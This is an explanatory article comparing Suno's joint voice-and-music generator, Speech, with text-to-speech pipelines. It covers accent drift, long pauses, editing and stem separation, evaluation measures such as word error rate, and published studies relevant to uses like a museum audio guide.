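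In *AI Voice Changed Accent*, AnneLanaway complained that several Australian voices in a tool for making training courses varied from American to British. The tool's maker confirmed that it had logged the behaviour and suggested going back from a model called v3 to an older one, Multilingual v2. Both names match ElevenLabs models. ElevenLabs' *Eleven v3 Audio Tags* advertises that v3 can switch accents in the middle of a sentence when the user adds a tag. A model that changes accent so easily on request may also be more likely to change it by accident, though one complaint can't establish that.

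Google's TTS has also drifted in accent. In *Is there an update to Gemini TTS?*, benniepie reports that an American voice read about half the text in a smooth British accent, but that they couldn't reproduce it.

These forum reports show that a system can drift without generating any music. We can't estimate from them how common drift is, because people seldom post about recordings that went well.

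### What tests of long recordings have found

To measure drift, researchers usually cut a recording into short pieces. A neural network turns each piece into a list of numbers, e, that represents the speaker's voice. The researchers then compare it with the list for a reference recording, r:

similarity = (e · r) / (|e| × |r|)

The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If the similarity falls during the recording, the voice is probably moving away from the reference.

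*A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) applied this to two-second pieces of long utterances, and similarity fell over time in every system tested. In *MOSS-TTS Technical Report*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested their autoregressive TTS model on scripts that took up to about an hour to read. They used ten scripts at each of six lengths in both English and Chinese.

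The model read every script in two ways, producing 240 recordings. In the first, it received a reference recording of the voice as a separate input. In the second, it treated the reference as the start of its own speech and continued from there. The table compares the shortest and longest scripts, with similarity scored so that 100 is a perfect match. Errors are wrong words in English and wrong characters in Chinese.

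| Language and method | Similarity, shortest | Similarity, longest | Errors, shortest | Errors, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, separate reference | 64.6 | 44.4 | 4.6% | 17.5% |
| English, continuing from reference | 63.5 | 51.2 | 6.6% | 29.5% |
| Chinese, separate reference | 69.3 | 60.1 | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Chinese, continuing from reference | 69.9 | 63.0 | 0.7% | 1.9% |

The voice usually went wrong before the words did. At the fourth of the six English lengths, voice similarity to a separate reference had dropped to 55.5, but the model still got only 3.8% of words wrong. Gong and colleagues concluded that gradual voice drift was the main obstacle to very long recordings, especially in English.

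One speech-only model's voice still drifted, even though its developers had screened background music out of the training data. This is the best evidence against blaming joint generation for drift.

*MagpieTTS-LF* (2026) measured similarity in ten-second pieces and found that it fell more over time for VibeVoice, the Microsoft model that sometimes adds unrequested music, than for any other system tested. This is only limited evidence for the opposite view, because VibeVoice differs from the other systems in many ways besides the music, and the comparison comes from the developers of the system that did best in it.

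Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech*, describe gradual voice changes in diffusion-based TTS, so autoregression isn't the only possible cause of drift. They are inconsistent about how common the problem is, writing both that these models often drift and that real cases are rare and ambiguous. Lacking real examples, they built 128 test recordings of 9 to 40 seconds and made half of them drift by joining or cross-fading different speakers.

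Huang and colleagues then gave language models the similarity scores between neighbouring segments and asked whether the speaker had changed. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 90.7%, compared with 61.7% for a simple fixed threshold. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. So software can detect fairly obvious artificial drift, but the test didn't measure how often diffusion models drift in normal use.

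All of these tests measure the speaker's identity, not their accent. A narrator could pick up a Melbourne accent partway through and still be recognisable as the same woman. Accent is harder to measure. *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS* (2025) reports that three of the measures it tried gave similar scores whether two recordings had the same accent or different ones. It settled on GenAID, an accent-identification network whose scores roughly matched the groups of English accents that linguists recognise. Running GenAID on successive pieces of a Speech track would be a sensible check of Brody's joke.

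Length also matters in a comparison with Speech. In *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) had a small version of the TTS model Qwen3-TTS read 144 call-centre scripts ten times each. In the worst of the ten readings, it got an average of 5.4% of words wrong on scripts under 500 words and 35.2% on those of 1,500 words or more. The model lost its place in the script, so it skipped passages or made up words.

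Five hundred words take about four minutes to read aloud at 120 words a minute, and most of the poems and pep talks people make with Speech are probably shorter. If a British accent drifts in a one-minute poem, the cause seems more likely to be a loosely specified accent than errors that build up over many minutes.

### Keeping an accent steady

The easiest remedy to try is a more specific request. Wondercraft suggests asking for "a British English accent, from the London region" instead of just a British one. In reply to AnneLanaway, another user recommended opening the script with an unmistakably Australian phrase such as "G'day mate!" and using Australian vocabulary throughout. This fits how autoregressive models work, since a strongly accented opening gives the model something consistent to build on, although that greeting wouldn't suit most museum guides.

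How much a description helps depends on the system. *MINT-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested TTS systems on about 1,000 plain-language voice requests in English and a similar number in Chinese. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how well each recording followed the request, from 1 to 3, and the researchers lowered a system's scores if it often got words wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.59 in English for style, which covers accent, speed, volume, emotion, personality and tone. On the same measure, the larger version of Ming-Omni-TTS, a family of models that can also put music under speech, scored 1.58 in English and 2.06 in Chinese.

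A Google model was therefore rating other Google models, which is a reason for some caution. However, its ratings agreed with people's almost as closely as people's ratings agreed with one another.

Developers can also give accent its own control. *CrossAccent-TTS* (2026) represents the speaker and the accent separately, so a user can strengthen the accent without choosing a new voice. Similarity to the target accent rose with each increase in strength, from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 and 1.

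*Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens* (2026) found that one form of guidance made long recordings much less stable when applied at a constant strength, especially a high one. Delaying the guidance improved stability but could make the voice less similar to the reference overall. The settings that gave the best match at the start were not reliably the best over a long recording, so a short preview is a poor way to choose them.

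Users can also set the voice with a reference recording. Google's current TTS models accept one and offer hundreds of ready-made voices that users can filter by accent. In the MOSS-TTS test, continuing from the reference recording kept the voice closer to the recording on the longest English scripts, but produced more wrong words.

A longer reference can even make the model misread more words. When Wang and colleagues lengthened theirs from under 15 seconds to about 120, the share of recordings with more than 30% of words wrong rose from 5% to 26%. They reduced these failures with software that tracks the model's place in the script. If the model skips ahead or gets stuck, the software goes back to where the problem began and tries again, temporarily forcing the model to follow the script. With the longest references, the share of failures fell below 1%. On the longest scripts, the worst-reading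 error rate for the small Qwen3-TTS model fell from 35.2% to 3.4%. The method barely helped another model, VoxCPM2, on scripts of 1,300 words or more.

Chunking, or generating a long script in short pieces, is the other common remedy. A reply to Lukas99 in *Long-form audio does not work with Chirp3 HD voices* recommends pieces of one to two minutes that start and end at natural breaks. Chunking reduces the amount of audio a producer has to generate, even if the risk of a shift per second stays the same. With the invented 1% chance of a shift per second, a producer would need an average of 3.3 attempts, or about 400 seconds of audio, to get one steady two-minute track. Four 30-second pieces would need an average of about 1.35 attempts each, or 162 seconds in total, because the producer repeats only the pieces that fail.

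However, the voice can change from one piece to the next, so chunking works best with a fixed voice. In a pipeline, the producer can join the pieces of narration first and then lay a single piano track underneath. But if Speech generated each piece separately, each would come with its own piano, and the joins could be more noticeable than the drift.

### Why pauses run long

In TTS systems that set durations in advance, a pause may be badly chosen, but it can't last longer than its set duration. In Tacotron 2 and many systems that predict codec tokens, a pause lasts until the model produces speech again.

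A small drop in the chance of resuming speech can make pauses much longer. Suppose a model generates 50 frames a second and, during a pause, has a 2% chance of resuming speech at each frame. The average pause lasts 50 frames, or one second, and about 5% of pauses last more than three seconds (0.98^150 ≈ 0.05). If the chance falls to 1%, the average pause lasts two seconds and 22% last more than three. These figures are invented, and a good model would also take into account how long the pause has already lasted. But each frame of silence is much like the one before, so the frames give the model little information about that.

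In extreme cases, speech never resumes after a pause. In *Silence in audio files generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview TTS*, user2794 reported that a text of about 500 characters sometimes produced 10 minutes and 55 seconds of audio, with a few spoken words followed by silence. Gemini-TTS cuts off its output at that length (655 seconds), so the model had apparently failed to stop. Repeating the request gave a normal recording. Another user reported a similar problem in *Issues with gemini-tts-2.5-pro in AI Studio*, with about ten minutes of blank noise after the first few sentences. Google has since released newer models, which may have fixed this, but these reports show that very long gaps can occur in a tool that generates only speech.

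Researchers train models to avoid less extreme errors too. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) lists abnormal silence, where a model inserts or extends a silence, among the common problems in TTS. To correct bad pauses, a language model marks where the pauses in a text should go. Professional annotators then pick out recordings with good and bad pauses, and the TTS model trains on their preferences.

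Some long pauses may result from a request for slower speech. *Beyond Two-stage Diffusion TTS* (2026) compared how two models read at three-quarters speed. Grad-TTS stretched everything evenly, and silence made up 6.4% of its recordings. The newer model put more of the extra time into pauses, so its recordings were 9.6% silence, compared with 7.2% for human recordings at normal speed. It also got slightly fewer words wrong than Grad-TTS (4.1% against 4.3%), so longer pauses aren't necessarily a fault. A parent who asks Speech for an "unhurried" narrator may get longer pauses as well as slower words.

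Punctuation can have the same effect. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*, a guide to one of its voice families, explains that an ellipsis can signal a dramatic pause. Someone who fills a dramatic reading with ellipses and also describes the voice as dramatic is asking for long pauses in both the script and the description.

### Whether music makes the gaps longer

Generating voice and music together could also cause long pauses. Five seconds of silence is unusual in a speech-only recording, so a well-trained model should rarely produce it, but five seconds of piano between two sung lines is ordinary in a song. If Suno adapted Speech from its song models, the model may have learned that several bars can pass without a voice, and it can fill that time with plausible music.

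The beat could lengthen pauses too. If the narrator finishes a sentence at the start of a three-second bar and would normally pause for one second, waiting for the next bar makes the pause three times as long.

This hypothesis appears to be untested. Music could even have the opposite effect, because the end of a bar is a clearer cue to start speaking again than silence is. A fair test would generate the same scripts many times with and without music, using the same model and voice description, and compare the gaps between sentences. Suno could easily run this test, but outsiders would first need a reliable way to turn the music off.

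### Controlling the length of a pause

The surest remedy is to set the timing explicitly, as SSML break tags do in conventional TTS. *MAGIC-TTS* (2026) adds similar control to a newer kind of model, letting the user set the duration of each small unit of text and the pause after it. Most neighbouring words have no pause between them, so the developers made sure that a pause of zero has no effect on the model, because otherwise the pause control would influence every word. They also left out the timing information for part of the training, so the model can still read naturally when the user doesn't specify any.

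The total length is easier to control. Gong and colleagues gave MOSS-TTS a target number of audio tokens, at 12.5 tokens a second, and the recordings missed the target length by about 0.7% on average. For English recordings between ten seconds and a minute, the average error was under 0.4%, or about a tenth of a second in a 30-second story. Setting the length limits how much silence a recording can contain, but the model could still put most of that silence in one long pause.

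Suno hasn't announced a pause or length setting for Speech. To try to shorten pauses, users can remove ellipses, ask for a steady pace and generate the track again. Cutting an overly long pause from the finished track would also remove part of the music, a problem producers can avoid when the voice is on a separate track.

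## Editing, correcting and comparing the results

Suppose the museum's audio guide is now two minutes long, and the curator likes everything except one word. The narrator pronounces "Nguyen" as "en-goo-yen", but the doctor's family wants something closer to "win".

### Correcting the name in a pipeline

The curator first needs the TTS system to pronounce the name correctly. Adobe's tool accepts a respelling, but phonetic notation is more exact. Deepgram (2026), which provides TTS to developers, lets them write a single word's pronunciation into a script in the International Phonetic Alphabet, where each symbol stands for one speech sound.

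The curator then regenerates the whole sentence, because a name generated alone rarely matches the pitch and pace of the words around it. If the old sentence lasted 6.4 seconds and the new one lasts 6.1, the producer starts it at the same point and leaves an extra 0.3 seconds of silence at the end to keep later sentences in place. The software mixes the voice with the same piano file, using the same ducking settings, so only the audio around that sentence changes.

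The new reading may sound brighter or slower than the speech around it, so the producer might need a few takes, each only six seconds long.

### Regenerating all or part of a mixed track

If the curator made the guide with Speech and has only the mixed file, there is no separate voice track to replace. The simplest repair is to type "Dr. Win" in the script and generate the whole track again. This may well fix the name, but the narrator, the reading and the piano can all change. Suppose the respelling works 80% of the time and the curator likes one new track in five. Only 16% of attempts will then succeed, so the curator needs about six on average and has to listen to more than 12 minutes of audio. (These rates are invented.)

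A better tool would regenerate only the faulty passage. The model would need to use the audio on both sides of the gap, so that the voice and the piano join up at each end. *SongEditor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a song generator that can do this. It can replace a whole section or selected lyrics, and can also generate the vocals and the accompaniment separately. A single model for voice and music can therefore make small repairs, but the developers have to build in that ability.

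Suno has similar tools for songs. When *Replace Section* (2024) launched, users had to select between 10 and 30 seconds of a song. With that minimum, correcting a half-second name would have meant replacing at least ten seconds of narration and piano. According to Suno's *Can I replace a section of a song?*, the user gets two new versions to choose from.

The v6 models allow smaller edits. In its release notes, Suno gives the example of changing "love" to "light" in a lyric while leaving the rest of the song intact. If this kind of edit works on speech, it is almost exactly what the curator needs.

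### Separating the voice from the piano

The curator could also split the mix into stems, replace the voice and mix again. Many separation programs start by turning the mix into a spectrogram. For each cell (one frequency band at one moment), a neural network trained on mixes whose original stems are available estimates the share r that belongs to the voice:

voice estimate = r × mix

music estimate = (1 − r) × mix

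A cell containing only an "s" sound should get an r near 1, and one containing only a held piano note should get an r near 0. Cells containing both voice and piano are harder to separate. If both are strong at 220 hertz, their waves may partly cancel, and no share of the weakened mix can restore both. Separation usually leaves traces of piano in the voice, traces of voice in the piano, and a watery sound where the estimates fluctuate.

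Researchers often measure the damage with the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), in decibels:

SDR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the true voice / power of the error)

The error is the difference between the estimated voice and the true one. In the museum's mix, the voice is 14 decibels louder than the ducked piano, so the untouched mix already has an SDR of about 14 decibels as an estimate of the voice. A high SDR for speech over quiet music may therefore be weak evidence of good separation. The improvement over the untouched mix is more informative.

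The quiet piano is also harder to recover than the voice. Suppose the software reduces the unwanted sound by 20 decibels. In the voice stem, the piano falls from −30 to −50 LUFS, which is 34 decibels below the voice and hard to hear. In the piano stem, the voice falls from −16 to −36 LUFS, only 6 decibels below the piano, so the listener can still hear a faint "en-goo-yen".

The curator needs the separated piano only under the sentence being replaced and can keep the original mix everywhere else. The new voice would be 20 units louder than what is left of the old one and would probably hide it, except during pauses.

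The replacement also has to sound like the same narrator. A voice-cloning TTS tool could work from the extracted voice stem, if its rules allow this. Suno's Voices feature is a poor fit because it requires the voice's owner to read a phrase aloud, and this narrator isn't a real person.

### Suno's stems and Studio

According to *We’ve made improvements to Stem Separation* (2026), Suno's software separates a mix into stems by regenerating each one with the company's latest model instead of cutting it out of the mix. Suno says this avoids traces of other instruments and a watery sound.

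However, a regenerated voice is a new recording that may differ slightly from the old one in accent or even wording, and the new stems may not add up to the original mix. This matters little for a guitar part, but a museum would have to check every name and date again. Suno gives no measurements of how closely the stems match, and there appear to be no independent ones for speech over music.

The tool has three modes. Auto Split sorts a track into up to 12 stems. The curator needs Split from Mix, which separates one part from everything else. Both modes are available to Pro and Premier subscribers. Advanced Split, which is only for Premier subscribers, offers a list of nearly 100 instruments.

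Premier subscribers also get Studio, a browser-based editor with a separate line for each track. Its effects include sidechain compression, a common way to lower music under a voice. Users can also export the tracks separately. An update in October made it easier to place clips that have no regular beat, such as unaccompanied vocals, according to Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026).

It isn't clear whether any of these tools can open a Speech track directly. Brody's announcement doesn't mention stems or editing. Suno wrote its instructions for stem separation and Studio 2.0 before Speech existed, and they refer to songs. The later release notes don't list Speech as supported.

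A subscriber could probably get around this by downloading a Speech track and uploading it again, since stem separation accepts uploaded music and Studio accepts WAV and MP3 files. A newer Studio setting can stretch added audio to match the project's tempo. It is best switched off for narration over piano, because stretching the piano would also change the speed of the voice.

Studio can also generate instruments to go with uploaded audio. A user could upload a voice from a TTS system and have Studio generate the piano to go with it, which would make Studio part of a pipeline. The user could then easily swap in the corrected name.

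*SepGen*, a joint model for video and sound, generates separate stems in the same run as the mix. *SepGen* (2026) reports that these stems scored higher than those from systems that generated a mix and then separated it with another tool. *UmbraTTS* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2025), also a joint model, generates speech with environmental sound and lets the user control the background volume. Suno could offer separate stems or volume control in Speech without giving up joint generation.

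### Counting wrong words

To compare Speech with a pipeline fairly, a tester would give both the same scripts and similar descriptions, allow the same number of attempts, and keep every result instead of picking the best. The most common measure of accuracy is word error rate (WER). A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and the tester compares its transcript with the script:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the script

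The museum's original script has 20 words when written out in full:

> Doctor Nguyen lit the lamp at sixteen Quay Street on the third of May nineteen twenty-one. It never went out.

Suppose the recogniser produces this:

> Doctor Nguyen lit the lamp at sixteen Key Street on third of May nineteen twenty-one. It never ever went out.

The recogniser has substituted "Key" for "Quay", deleted "the" and inserted "ever", so the WER is 3/20, or 15%. But "Key" and "Quay" sound the same, so the narrator may have said that word correctly. The recogniser might also transcribe "en-goo-yen" as "Nguyen", because its training makes that name likely after "Doctor". The WER would then leave out the one mistake the curator cares about. Even if it is counted, one wrong name adds only 0.4 percentage points to the WER of a 240-word narration.

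Background music can also cause transcription errors. In a pipeline, the tester can measure the effect of the mix on the recogniser by transcribing the voice before and after adding the music. This check isn't possible with a joint model that produces only a mix. Separating the voice first would help, but the separation software could remove consonants or, if it regenerates the voice, repair them.

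Having people write down what they hear is a better test of whether speech is intelligible over music, ideally using unfamiliar scripts with words that are hard to guess. The tester should compare the systems once at their default volumes and once with the same difference in volume between voice and music. At default volumes alone, a pipeline could score higher just by making its music almost inaudible. Matching the difference is only approximate for a track generated jointly, because the voice and music must first be separated.

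### Judging the voice and the music

Listeners can also rate how natural a recording sounds, and the average of their ratings is called the mean opinion score. A single rating for the whole track can't separate a good voice from pleasant music, so it helps to have listeners rate the voice and the music separately.

Detecting small differences between these averages takes many ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and each system gets 100 independent ratings, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.14, so a gap of 0.15 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 ratings each, the standard error falls to about 0.045, and the same gap would be fairly convincing evidence of a real difference.

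Running the accent-identification network GenAID on each track could help check whether the accent stays consistent, but it would miss a narrator who has the wrong accent from start to finish, and the music could affect the results. A few listeners who know the accent well would be a useful check.

There is no equally standard measure of how well the music follows the words. Scores such as CLAP can show whether a clip contains roughly the music in its description, but they reveal little about whether a chord arrives at the right moment. One possible test is to play listeners each clip twice, once as generated and once with the music moved by a few seconds. If they have no preference, the original timing added little. Moving the music is easy in a pipeline, which keeps it on a separate track, but for Speech the test would again depend on the quality of the stems.

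### Published comparisons

Two studies from 2026 directly compare joint and separate generation of speech with background audio. Neither includes Suno Speech.

For *Dasheng AudioGen*, the researchers built a pipeline from Qwen3-TTS for speech, MusicGen for music and TangoFlux for sound effects. They measured WER on thousands of ten-second English clips:

| Contents of the clip | Qwen3-TTS voice alone | Pipeline | Joint model |
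|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 14.8% | 13.1% | 23.0% |
| Speech and music | 15.6% | 24.3% | 22.0% |
| Speech and sound effects | 13.6% | 49.2% | 23.0% |
| All three | 14.9% | 62.1% | 29.0% |

The joint model had a lower WER than the pipeline in every mixed category. The other columns suggest that mixing caused the difference, because the pipeline's voice was more accurate than the joint model's until the researchers added the background. Their pipeline started the tracks together and mixed them, and they don't describe a ducking step.

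With music, mixing raised the pipeline's error rate by almost 9 percentage points. Reversing a little over a quarter of that increase would have brought the pipeline level with the joint model, and turning the music down might well have been enough to do so. This estimate is rough because the voice-alone figures come from slightly different style instructions, which also explains the small gap in the first row.

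The researchers also had 20 audio professionals rate realism and overall quality, with each judging five sets of clips per category. They clearly preferred the joint model for speech with music, and also preferred it for speech alone, where there was nothing to coordinate. The researchers had told them to reward audio that sounded like a real-world recording, and the joint model was trained on such recordings, including their room sound and interference. That probably counted against the cleaner TTS voice, which a museum, for example, might prefer.

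*HoliDubber* (Guan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the other comparison, using a model that adds speech and background sound to silent video. It tests generating both together against a pipeline in which the same model generates only the speech and AudioLDM adds the background. This is a useful control because the voices come from the same system. On 1,000 clips, the joint version got 12.8% of words wrong, compared with 16.7% for the pipeline. Listeners rated the joint version 3.96 and the pipeline 3.81.

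The mix again put the pipeline at a disadvantage. Guan and colleagues made the speech and the background equally loud, whereas Torcoli and colleagues recommended a large difference in loudness. The background model also received neither the video nor the speech. Only 8.2% of the clips contained music, so most of the test concerned sounds such as traffic, echo and electrical hum.

The real recordings had a WER of 14.5%, higher than the joint model's. Guan and colleagues warn, when discussing another test, that background sound can interfere with the recogniser and inflate the error rate, so the higher WER doesn't mean that real people spoke less accurately.

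These studies are good evidence that joint generation beats careless mixing, but they don't show that it beats a pipeline that uses ducking or a voice-aware music generator.

A joint model's design may also matter. *Joint Language Modeling for In-the-Wild Speech-Scene Generation with Distinct Token Representations* (2026) describes a model with separate tokens for speech and the sounds around it. The model's speech was easier to understand than that of comparison systems trained on the same simulated data. The paper covers environmental sound, not music, but its result fits the evidence from songs that separate tokens help with the words.

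No study comparing Speech with a pipeline was found. The only independent test found is Digimuziek's single Dutch recording, which has no pipeline version for comparison.

### Choosing an approach for a job

Suno Speech suits quick personal pieces, such as a birthday poem or a friend's text message read over an epic score. The user doesn't have to find music, set its volume or learn to use an editor. An accent that shifts partway through may even make a 30-second joke funnier, and if the joke comes out badly, the user can easily generate another.

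A pipeline suits audiobooks better than a joint model. A ten-hour book at 120 words a minute has 72,000 words, so an error rate of 0.5% leaves 360 mistakes to correct. With a pipeline, the producer can replace each faulty sentence without changing the rest. Many audiobooks also have little or no music, which removes the main reason to use a joint model.

A pipeline is also the safer choice for translated versions, because the museum could keep its piano track and replace only the voice. If the Spanish narration runs 2 minutes 15 seconds, the producer needs 15 more seconds of music, or five bars at the piano's tempo. With Speech, each language would probably get a new narrator and a new piano part. If Speech supports the languages, that might be acceptable for a set of bedtime stories, and the music could fit each language's timing better.

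Safety instructions, advertisements and long-running series need exact wording or the same voice every time. A pipeline lets the producer save the voice and keep approved sentences unchanged. A producer who regenerated a whole Speech track would have to recheck even the parts that were already right.

For a dramatic reading that depends on the music, a producer could reasonably try both Suno Speech and a text-to-speech pipeline. Suno Speech can quickly provide ideas for the mood and the rhythm of the pauses, and the producer can keep the result if it needs no corrections. If the client later changes a line, rebuilding the piece with separate tracks may take less time than trying to generate the same performance again.
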